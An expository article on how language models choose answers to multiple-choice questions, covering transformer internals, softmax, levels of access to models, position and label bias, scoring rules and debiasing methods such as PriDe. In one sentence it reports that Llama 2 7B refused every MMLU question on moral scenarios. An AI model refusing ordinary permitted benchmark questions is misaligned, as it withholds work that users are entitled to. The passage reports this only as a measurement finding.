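# How language models select an answer, and what can be learned about it with and without access to their internals

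## Multiple-choice answers, transformer layers and levels of access

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Answer selection is the computation by which the model picks and outputs one of several possible answers to a question in the text. Researchers mostly study it with multiple-choice questions, because these have few possible answers and the model can reply with a single letter. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The parts of a transformer determine how answer selection can happen and what an outsider can observe of it.

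### One question and its two tasks

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple multiple-choice question. The prompt states that corn is yellow and asks what color corn is. It then lists yellow, grey, blue and pink on four lines labeled A, B, C and D, and ends with "The correct answer is:". The model should continue with A.

The letters are the labels, and the words beside them are the option texts. To output A for the right reason, the model has to find the right option (yellow) and then name its label. The second task is label binding, for which Wiegreffe and colleagues use the older term "symbol binding". The two tasks are separate, because moving yellow to the third line changes the right label to C but leaves the right option the same.

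A model can fail at choosing the answer or at matching it to its label. If it outputs B, it may have taken grey to be the color of corn and named grey's label correctly, or it may have settled on yellow and attached the wrong letter. The corn question is designed to make the first task trivial by giving away the answer in the prompt, so an error points to label binding. A medical exam question doesn't give away the answer, so an error could come from either task.

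Evaluators of early language models appended each option's text to the question in turn, without labels, and compared the scores the model gave the results. This method involves only the first task. When the prompt includes labels, the evaluator needs to run the model only once. The evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the largest, even if another token is more likely than all four.

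### From tokens to scores

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The details of this step can mislead an observer. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that some tokenizers include the preceding space in the answer token, so "A" with a space and "A" without one are different vocabulary entries with different probabilities.

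The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers of the model change it only by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

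The attention heads add their outputs first, and then the feed-forward layer (FFN) adds its own. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models that Wiegreffe and colleagues examine each have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 heads per model.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes three vectors at each position by multiplying the residual stream by three learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at this position and all earlier ones, and a good match earns a large weight. It then adds up the values in proportion to those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the sum into something the head can add to the residual stream:

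$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The query and key determine how much the head attends to each token, and the value is the information it carries over. If a head at the final colon puts a weight of 0.9 on the token A, A's value vector makes up nine tenths of the mixture. Even a large weight may have little effect, because the value vector may be small or have no bearing on the answer.

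A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. In a common interpretation described by Ferrando and colleagues, the first matrix holds pattern detectors, and the second holds the vector that each detector adds when its pattern is present. A feed-forward layer can therefore change what the attention heads have brought to the final colon, but it cannot fetch anything from the line with option A. Components in different layers or at different positions can communicate only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition.

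A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block of an ordinary transformer layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The residual stream, attention heads and output matrix work as they do in an ordinary model, but anyone tracing an answer must also record which experts the router used at each position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the output matrix, which many papers call the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the final residual stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the logit of A is also a sum, with contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original token vector. However, transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, by a factor that depends on the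 whole vector, so this split is exact only if the analyst holds that factor fixed.

### What softmax keeps and what it discards

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This example uses only the four labels, with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The right half of the table shows the same calculation with 3 added to each logit.

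| Label | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability | Logit plus 3 | $e^{z+3}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.6 | 0.81 | 7 | 1096.6 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.11 |
| C | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.04 |
| D | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 67.4 | 1 | | 1354.2 | 1 |

Adding 3 to every logit multiplies each entry in the third column, and their total, by $e^3$ (about 20.1), so the factor cancels when each entry is divided by the total. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so even a high logit for A doesn't show how probable A is unless the other options' logits are known. A's logit is 2 higher than B's, which makes A $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as B, whether the logits are 4 and 2 or 104 and 102.

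In a real model the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so a constant cancels only if it is added to every token's logit. Suppose that all the other tokens together also come to 67.4 in the third column. The four labels then share half the probability, and A has about 40 per cent. Adding 3 to only the four labels raises A to about 77 per cent, but A is still 7.4 times as probable as B. The increase comes entirely from the model being more likely to reply with a label, though an analyst could easily mistake it for a stronger preference for yellow over the other answers.

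### Reading from left to right

The sum in the formula for an attention head runs over positions $j \le i$, that is, up to the current position and no further. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) spells out how transformers enforce this: the match score for every later position is minus infinity, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, softmax gives that position no weight. Information flows forwards only. (To speak of the model "reading" is loose, since the hardware usually computes all the positions of a prompt side by side. The mask makes the result the same as if it had gone strictly from left to right.)

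The model therefore has no access to option B while it processes option A. At the token "yellow", the residual stream can draw on the question and the statement that corn is yellow, so it may well encode that yellow fits, but not that yellow fits better than grey, which comes later. This hardly matters for the corn question. If the question were which of four cities has the most inhabitants, the model could not determine the answer at the first city and would have to compare the cities at later positions.

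*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) explains that later tokens can read the states at earlier positions but cannot update them. When the model reaches pink, what it stored at yellow stays the same. The states at option D can therefore draw on all three other options, while those at option A can draw on none. Swapping two options changes what the model can compute at each of them, even though a human reader would consider it the same question.

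The same rule applies to labels. In the list of options, the letter A comes before its option text, so the residual stream at the letter can carry the word "yellow" from the earlier statement about corn, but it cannot yet encode that A stands for yellow. The model can link the label to its option text only at the "yellow" that follows the letter, or at a later token.

The final colon is free of these limits because it comes last in the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that it is the only position with access to the whole prompt, and that its logits give the next token. Anything the model has computed about the options at earlier positions must reach the final colon before the model can output a label. Once the model outputs a token, that token is added to the text, and later positions can attend to it.

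### Five levels of access

How much of this an observer can see depends on who runs the model and what they make available. Access can be divided into five levels.

At the lowest level of access, the observer gets **sampled text**. The model draws a token according to its probabilities, and the observer sees "A". With the probabilities in the table, about one run in five would end in another label, so a single reply is weak evidence of how the model weighs the options. A hundred runs would give A about 81 times, give or take four, which is a fair estimate of its probability, but an option with a chance of one in ten thousand would probably never appear.

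The next level adds the **log-probabilities of some tokens**. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. In the table, it is about −0.21 for A and −2.21 for B. Subtracting B's from A's gives 2, exactly the difference between their logits, from a single run. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an interface that returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and support for such settings differs between models, particularly among the newer reasoning models. If D is not among the 20, the observer learns only that it is no more likely than the last token on the list.

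With **all logits**, the observer has a score for every entry in the vocabulary and can check whether the word "yellow" was competing with the letter A, or whether the model was about to output a line break. The logits also contain the common constant that softmax discards, but it doesn't affect which token the model outputs. Companies have a reason to withhold this level of access, and to be careful even with the level below. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from the log-probabilities it returns.

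**Internal states** are the residual stream at each position and layer, the attention weights, and the numbers inside the feed-forward layers. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a 30-token prompt produces about 3.9 million numbers from the residual stream alone. An observer with access to these states can look for the layer at which the final colon first carries information about the answer. Testing whether a state matters for the answer requires changing it, not just reading it, and following the change through to the output.

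The highest level of access is **weights with gradients**. The weights are the model's learned matrices. They include the output matrix, which an observer needs to convert an internal state into scores over tokens. A gradient measures how much a chosen output, such as the difference between the scores for A and B, would change with a tiny change to any weight or internal state. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model or run the same version years later.

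An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run, so anyone with suitable hardware has this highest level of access. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface or something similar. The developer of a closed-weight model decides which level of access outsiders get.

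Papers usually group the levels of access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. They largely agree that black-box access means submitting queries and seeing outputs, but they differ on what counts as grey-box. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the returned probability of an output as its example. Charnock and colleagues also include log-probabilities, all logits and even a view of the activations, and they reserve white-box access for evaluators who can change internal states or use gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also lists activations among the things a grey-box user might see, yet its table of techniques marks the study of internal mechanisms as impossible with grey-box access. The paper adds a category, "de facto white-box" access, for users who can run any process on a model but cannot copy its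 parameters.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" in yet another sense. The paper is about investigating incidents, and its typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses another firm's model. The company has the logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but nothing from inside the model. It could have the full text of the corn question without having a probability for B.

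The narrow sense of "grey-box" is the most useful for answer selection. In this sense, grey-box access covers token probabilities and logits, and white-box access covers internal states and weights. The grey-box category is still coarse, because it includes both an observer who sees 20 log-probabilities and one who sees every logit. Only the observer who sees every logit can be certain of finding all four answer labels.

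## What the text of the answers shows

An observer who sees only a model's answers can still control the prompt. They can change one part of it, such as the order of the options, and check whether the answer changes too. Researchers mostly use such experiments to look for selection bias, which is a preference for a label or a position in the list whatever the option says. Five experiments are common:

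| Experiment | Hypothesis it tests | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | The place in the list affects the answer | The label usually changes with the place |
| Change the labels and keep the order | The label affects the answer | Unusual labels can make label binding harder |
| Remove the labels | The bias depends on having labels | The form of the reply and the scoring change too |
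| Remove the question | The options alone give the answer away | The model may guess the question or know it from training |
| Repeat the same prompt | The answer varies by chance | A biased answer can be perfectly stable |

### Fifty answers with many D's

The simplest sign of selection bias is an uneven count of answers. Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, describes a system built on Claude Sonnet 5 that finds scientific papers and answers questions about them. On 50 multiple-choice questions it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. An even spread would be 12.5 each. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from that:

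$$\chi^2 = \frac{(8-12.5)^2 + (8-12.5)^2 + (12-12.5)^2 + (22-12.5)^2}{12.5} = \frac{131}{12.5} \approx 10.5$$

There are 3 degrees of freedom, because the fourth count follows from the other three. If every label were equally likely each time, a value this high would occur in about 1.5 per cent of cases.

However, a perfect system will choose D often if D is often the true answer. The paper's own results suggest that the true answers are spread unevenly, although Chauhan assumes a roughly even spread. After a correction, the system got 46 of the 50 questions right and chose D 20 times. At most four of those D's can be wrong, so D is the true answer to at least 16 questions. It could be the true answer to as many as 24, if all four errors were on questions where the system should have chosen D but didn't.

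The system originally made eight errors. If 16 of the correct answers were D, at least six of the eight errors were wrongly chosen D's, which would be a strong sign of bias. If 22 or more were D, the system didn't choose D too often.

Even if the true answers were evenly spread, we could not tell from the counts what caused the excess of D answers. D was always the label on the last line, so a preference for the letter D and a preference for the last position would both predict the same 22 answers.

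Chauhan's correction was a majority vote over the system's answers to each question with the options in three orders (original, reversed and rotated), while the labels still ran from A to D. If all three answers differed, the original stood. The vote changed four answers, all from wrong to right, and accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt, all four would be improvements one time in sixteen. Chauhan writes that all the corrections went in the predicted direction, but the number of D's fell only from 22 to 20, so at most three of the four changes can have been away from D. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to order, since a vote over three runs in the same order can remove random errors too.

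The vote can't distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last line, because D is on the last line in all three orders. It also doesn't fully cancel a preference for the last line. A model that always chose that line could vote for three different options, and the tie rule would then keep its original answer, D. To cancel the preference, each option has to appear on each line equally often, which takes at least four orders for four options. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a finding by Hanna and Feng that cycling the options through the lines in this way often improves accuracy.

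### Separating the letter from the place

To tell the two preferences apart, an observer has to break the link between letter and line. One way is to label the list backwards:

| Labels from top to bottom | Preference for "D" leads to | Preference for the last place leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D, on the last line | D, on the last line |
| D, C, B, A | D, on the first line | A, on the last line |

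Backward lists are rare in ordinary text, so the model may have more trouble matching labels to answers. The resulting errors could look like a change of preference.

A smaller change is to keep the options in the same order and replace their labels. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2 per cent of the time with the usual letters, 9.8 per cent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 per cent with digits. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the figures were 18.0, 14.7 and 18.2 per cent. Both models therefore chose the first option less often than the 25 per cent expected from an even spread, whichever labels were used. The paper concludes that the bias depends mainly on position and only secondarily on the label tokens. This is evidence against an older explanation, that selection bias comes from the probability models give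 to tokens such as "A" regardless of the question. Labels could still have some effect, because "A" and "1" both mark the first item of a list and a model could treat them alike for that reason.

### Removing the labels and the content

Without labels, the model has to reply with the option text, so it can't favor a letter. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested this with four models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6 per cent with labels and the original order, 67.1 per cent without labels, and 64.6 per cent with shuffled options. With both changes, it scored 23.8 per cent, and the other three models also fell to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

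The lowest scores more likely reflect a scoring fault than the models' true skill, free of bias, which is how Jeong and colleagues interpret them. Removing the labels and rearranging the options each lowered Haiku's score by no more than about three points when done alone. Their full method does both, and with it Haiku gave the right answer in all five runs on 332 of 500 questions. One fault that would produce scores close to 25 per cent is a program looking up the chosen position in the unshuffled list.

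The full method starts from prompts with no content. A typical one tells the model that it must choose and asks which option it would pick, followed by random letters as options. After 1,000 such prompts, the share of choices at each place, $p_i$, serves as an estimate of the model's position bias. The method then puts the correct answer at place $i$ with a probability $q_i$ that is higher where $p_i$ is lower. If the model chose by position alone, its chance of being right, $\ell$, would be:

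$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}, \qquad \ell = \sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

Suppose a model chooses the four positions 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. SCOPE then puts the correct answer in those positions 12, 16, 24 and 48 per cent of the time, so the model would be right by position alone in 19 per cent of cases. Random placement would give 25 per cent, whatever the model's preferences. SCOPE therefore puts biased models at a disadvantage, rather than just removing the advantage of a lucky position. It also assumes that a preference on empty prompts carries over to real questions.

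Jeong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They moved the correct answers to the position that each model had chosen least often. Haiku's score fell from 67.0 to 53.3 per cent, while the other three models lost between 2.0 and 6.1 points.

### Whether the bias has shrunk

Newer studies run a similar test with the correct answer in every position. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions and left the other two options in place. Some models did worse when the correct answer was D, although earlier work had reported a preference for A. Lelièvre and colleagues note that their test can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position.

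Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to about 14,000 MMLU questions and to larger models. They report the gap between each model's accuracy at its best position and at its worst. This table gives some of their results in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
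| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The bias is generally smaller in larger models, though Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when it answers directly. The examples in the prompt raised the gap for the smallest model from 15.3 to 56.9 points, perhaps because the correct answers in those examples were unevenly spread over the labels.

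Li and colleagues also tested other languages, having the models write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed between 1.6 and 3.4 points in all four languages. With only 1,425 questions per position in these languages, chance alone could produce a gap of about two points, so DeepSeek-V4 showed almost no measurable bias. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese is far too large to be due to chance.

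A smaller gap doesn't have to mean that the model has lost its preference for a position. *Bits or permutations?* splits the bias into two factors. Let $f$ be the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, and let $r_k$ be the share of answers with label $k$ on those questions. If every option appears equally often in every place, the questions with a stable choice contribute equally to all four labels. The overall share of label $k$ is then:

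$$s_k = \frac{1-f}{4} + f r_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_k - \frac{1}{4} = f\left(r_k - \frac{1}{4}\right)$$

If a model's choice changes on 10 per cent of questions and it answers A on 45 per cent of those, its overall share of A's is only 27 per cent. A more capable model changes its choice on fewer questions, so its overall bias is smaller even if it favours A just as strongly when it is unsure.

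High scores make the bias hard to detect in the same way. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on eight reasoning models taking the American law school admission test. Five of them scored between 97 and 99 per cent on the larger set of 1,037 questions, so position bias could account for at most about 30 wrong answers per model. *Bits or permutations?* also cites Tamba's study of four commercial models, where position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent.

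Questions without a clear right answer avoid this ceiling. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave several models scenarios about military escalation and randomized the order of the five possible answers in each run. Claude chose the option listed first in 22.1 per cent of its 29,580 answers, and the option in each of the other places in between 18.8 and 20.0 per cent. This preference for the first place is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the count of D's in PageRecall, this test needs no assumption about the true answers, because random ordering gives every option the same chance of appearing in each place.

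Order also still affects how models compare two options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models judged pairs of research designs and often chose the original design in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest effects. Yet in 92 per cent of the cases where it chose the original in only one order, its explanation identified the relevant flaw in the other design. The order could therefore change its choice even when it was able to spot the flaw.

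### When the model writes the question

Models also have a position bias when they write multiple-choice questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models for about 1,000 questions each on five school subjects and recorded where the models put the correct answers. Llama models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favored B, and Gemini models favored B and C. Nearly all used D too rarely. The chi-square statistic ranged from 52 for Mistral 7B to 508 for Gemini 3 Pro, so greater capability did not remove the bias.

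Tang and colleagues then asked the models for questions without labels. The share of correct answers in first place rose for nine of the ten models, and for DeepSeek-Reasoner it rose from 28.5 to 55.2 per cent. This suggests that labels were not the source of the bias, since removing them would then have reduced it. Directly telling the models to balance the positions made the spread more even, especially for the larger and reasoning models.

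Deciding where to put the correct answer in a question is different from choosing an answer, so a model that rarely puts the correct answer last does not necessarily avoid the last option when it takes a test. The placement still affects tests that models write. Llama 3.1 8B put 47.9 per cent of its correct answers first, so anyone who always answered A would score about 48 per cent on its questions.

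### Removing the question

Options can also give away the answer through their content. In 2024 Balepur and colleagues gave models the options without the question to see how often they still chose correctly. A score above chance can come from a clue in the options, such as one carefully qualified statement among three crude ones, but the model may also have inferred the question from the options or seen the whole item in training. Success without the question doesn't show that the model ignores the question when it is included.

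*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested whether position bias could explain such scores on legal benchmarks. It gave three models the options from 400 questions and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. The average scores across the four positions were within 2.2 points of those from a single order, so position bias did not explain the models' success. Reordering the options is the usual remedy for position bias, but it doesn't stop a model from recognizing an option wherever it appears.

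### Repeated runs and causal effects

To attribute a changed answer to the order of the options, an observer needs to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. With the probabilities from the earlier softmax example (0.81 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.04 each for C and D), two runs of the same prompt would give different answers about 33 per cent of the time. If reversing the options also changed a third of the answers, that would not be evidence that the order had an effect.

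Lelièvre and colleagues measured this kind of variation by running their 899 questions 20 times on eight models. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.43 percentage points. Variation this small can't explain a drop of several points when the correct answer moves to a different position among the options. But stable answers don't prove knowledge, because a model that always chose the last option would give the same answers every time.

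With repeated runs as a baseline, reordering measures a causal effect of the input on the output. The observer decides the order, so a difference between the two sets of answers can't come from one set having harder questions. For the corn question, the effect is the probability of answering "yellow" when it comes first minus the probability when it comes last. Likewise, moving the correct answers caused Haiku's fall from 67.0 to 53.3 per cent. The answers don't show whether Haiku evaluated the options differently in their new places or chose the right option but output the wrong label.

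## What the probabilities of the answer tokens add

Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its most likely token, so it outputs A whether A has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Token probabilities show how close the choice was, and they can reveal a preference for a label even when it is too slight to ever change the answer. To use them, an observer has to decide which tokens to score and how to turn the scores into an answer.

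### Four scoring rules

Evaluators mainly use these four rules:

| Rule | What decides the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | The probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token | The model must be able to bind labels |
| Text likelihood | The probability of each option text after the question | Short and common texts have an advantage |
| Length-normalized likelihood | The log-probability of each option text per token or character | Long, predictable texts can have an advantage |
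| Generated answer | What the model writes | Someone has to work out which option the reply means |

For an option text $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, following a prompt $x$, the text likelihood and its normalized version are:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}), \qquad \ell_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{\ell(a)}{m}$$

The evaluator supplies the text of each option and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, so the model doesn't generate anything. A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token tends to lower the sum. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that the shortest option may therefore often have the highest raw sum.

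Dividing by length can overcorrect. Suppose a question asks where a treaty was signed, and the model gives two of the options these log-probabilities:

| Option text | Each token | Sum | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.32 |
| Rio de Janeiro | −4.0, −0.1, −0.1 | −4.2 | −1.4 | −0.30 |

The model gives Paris about 13 times the probability of Rio de Janeiro, but Rio de Janeiro ranks first on both normalized scores. Once "Rio" is in the text, the rest of the name is almost certain, so those later tokens raise the average.

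Wording causes another problem. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes how different correct answers compete for probability when only one of them is on the list. Asked for the color of corn without a list, a model may give some of its probability to "golden", which lowers the score of "yellow". A text can also score well just because it is common. One correction subtracts the score that the text gets without the question:

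$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid \text{“Answer:”})$$

This correction measures how much the question raises the probability of the option text. It takes extra computation, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, uses it only where there is a strong reason to. For yes-or-no questions, OLMES applies no correction because both answers are single tokens.

Single-token labels also make length correction unnecessary. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) gives this as a reason to list the options in the prompt, because the choice of normalization is partly arbitrary and affects how models rank.

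### How far the rules disagree

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU in two ways. Each prompt included five solved examples, and random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
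| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model seems to know nothing when scored by label, but it scores seven points above guessing when scored by option text. That margin is far too large to be chance on a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the model has some of the knowledge but can't do the label binding. They support this with an artificial task that needs no factual knowledge, in which the model only has to give the label of an option named in the prompt. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance on this task. That model's label score on MMLU is also higher than its option-text score, so text likelihood is not simply a purer measure of knowledge.

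Label scoring requires the model to use labels, and it also shows the model every option in the prompt, while text scoring usually scores each option without showing the others. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes a hybrid that separates these two differences by listing the options without labels and then scoring their texts. If a model does well on the hybrid and badly with labels, label binding is the likelier cause, since the model saw all the options in both cases. Qian and colleagues found that scoring texts without a list worked better for small models, while labels became more competitive in larger ones, which fits the Chinchilla results.

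The rules can even disagree about whether a change to a model helped or harmed it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed models by storing their weights in 4 bits instead of 16. They tested SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions that each offer a correct and a made-up answer:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy after compression |
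|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | +9.8 points |
| Text likelihood | +0.8 points |
| Likeliest label, original order | −13.6 points |
| Likeliest label, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

The model and the questions were the same in every row. Averaging over both orders nearly halved the apparent loss, so part of the −13.6 came from a change in the model's preference for a label or position. Across all eight models, the effects of compression measured by label and by text had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas measurement noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. All eight have fewer than two billion parameters, and many models of that size can barely use labels, so the disagreement may be much smaller in large models.

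### Separating the label from the content

When a model gives A a probability of 0.7, some of that may come from the option text and some from a preference for A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced a method called PriDe to separate the two. It assumes that the probability of each label is proportional to a prior for the label multiplied by a preference for the content beside it:

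$$P(\text{label}_i) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}_i)\; P_{\text{content}}(\text{text}_i)$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the case of two options easy to solve by hand. The log-odds of A are the logarithm of P(A) divided by P(B). Let $t$ be the tilt towards A and $c$ the preference for yellow over grey. Swapping the two texts reverses the sign of $c$ and leaves $t$ alone:

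| Order | P(A) | Log-odds of A | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is yellow, B is grey | 0.7 | 0.85 | $t + c$ |
| A is grey, B is yellow | 0.4 | −0.41 | $t - c$ |

The tilt, 0.22, is the mean of the two log-odds, and the content preference, 0.63, is half their difference. The tilt alone would give A a probability of about 55 per cent, and the content preference alone would lead the model to choose yellow about 65 per cent of the time.

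The tilt does not show in the greedy answers here. The model outputs A in the original order and B after the swap, and both stand for yellow, so a permutation test on the text alone would find no bias. The tilt changes the greedy answer only on questions where the content preference is weaker than 0.22 in either direction, and there the model answers A in both orders.

Sampling many answers can also reveal the tilt, but much less precisely than log-probabilities, which require only two runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's interface didn't return probabilities in 2023, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to estimate them. In the corn example, 100 samples in each order would give the tilt a standard error of about 0.15. A tilt of 0.22 on one question would then be hard to tell from zero, although the average over many questions would show whether there is a tilt.

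With four options, PriDe cycles the option texts through the four positions, so that each text appears once beside each label. It then averages each label's log-probabilities over the four runs. The model's preferences among the texts contribute equally to each label's average, so any remaining difference between labels is the prior. Zheng and colleagues estimate this prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5 per cent, and average the estimates. For the rest of the questions, they run the model once and divide each label's probability by that label's prior.

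Subtracting the tilt mostly affects close decisions. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.52 on a new question, or log-odds of 0.08. Subtracting the tilt of 0.22 leaves −0.14, and the answer changes to B. If the probability were 0.7, the answer would still be A. In tests on 20 models, Zheng and colleagues found that the method typically changed low-confidence answers, and that the new answer was usually among the model's top two. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

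PriDe assumes that the content preference doesn't depend on the order of the options. This can't be exactly true of a transformer, since it processes the options from left to right. With two options, an observer can't detect the error, because the formula has two unknowns and can fit any two measurements. Four options in four orders give 12 independent log-odds for six unknowns, so an observer can check how well the formula fits.

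The method also cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, since A is on the first line in both orders. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the letters matter more. Their evidence is how much accuracy varied depending on whether the right answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 with the labels shuffled and 1.0 with no labels. However, removing the labels also changes the task, and for two Llama 2 models the spread rose slightly. Position seems to matter more for the newer models that chose the first option about equally often with Latin and Cyrillic letters. PriDe can remove the combined bias without showing whether letter or position matters more.

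### The first token and the written answer

Scoring the likeliest label assumes that the model is about to answer with a label. Models trained for conversation often begin with something else, such as "Sure". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the likeliest label at the first token with the answer that the model went on to write. They used a trained classifier to identify the written answers. These are some of their results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter:

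| Model | Questions where the two differed | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods disagreed on more than half the questions, even though their accuracies were only about six points apart. Similar accuracies are therefore poor evidence that two methods choose the same answers.

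Some of the mismatch came from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, but the first-token method still recorded a label for each. The prompt also mattered. On questions from opinion surveys, Wang and colleagues added a sample question with the answer C to show the format. The first-token method then recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when they only told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt, except for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers, where the two methods were about equally robust.

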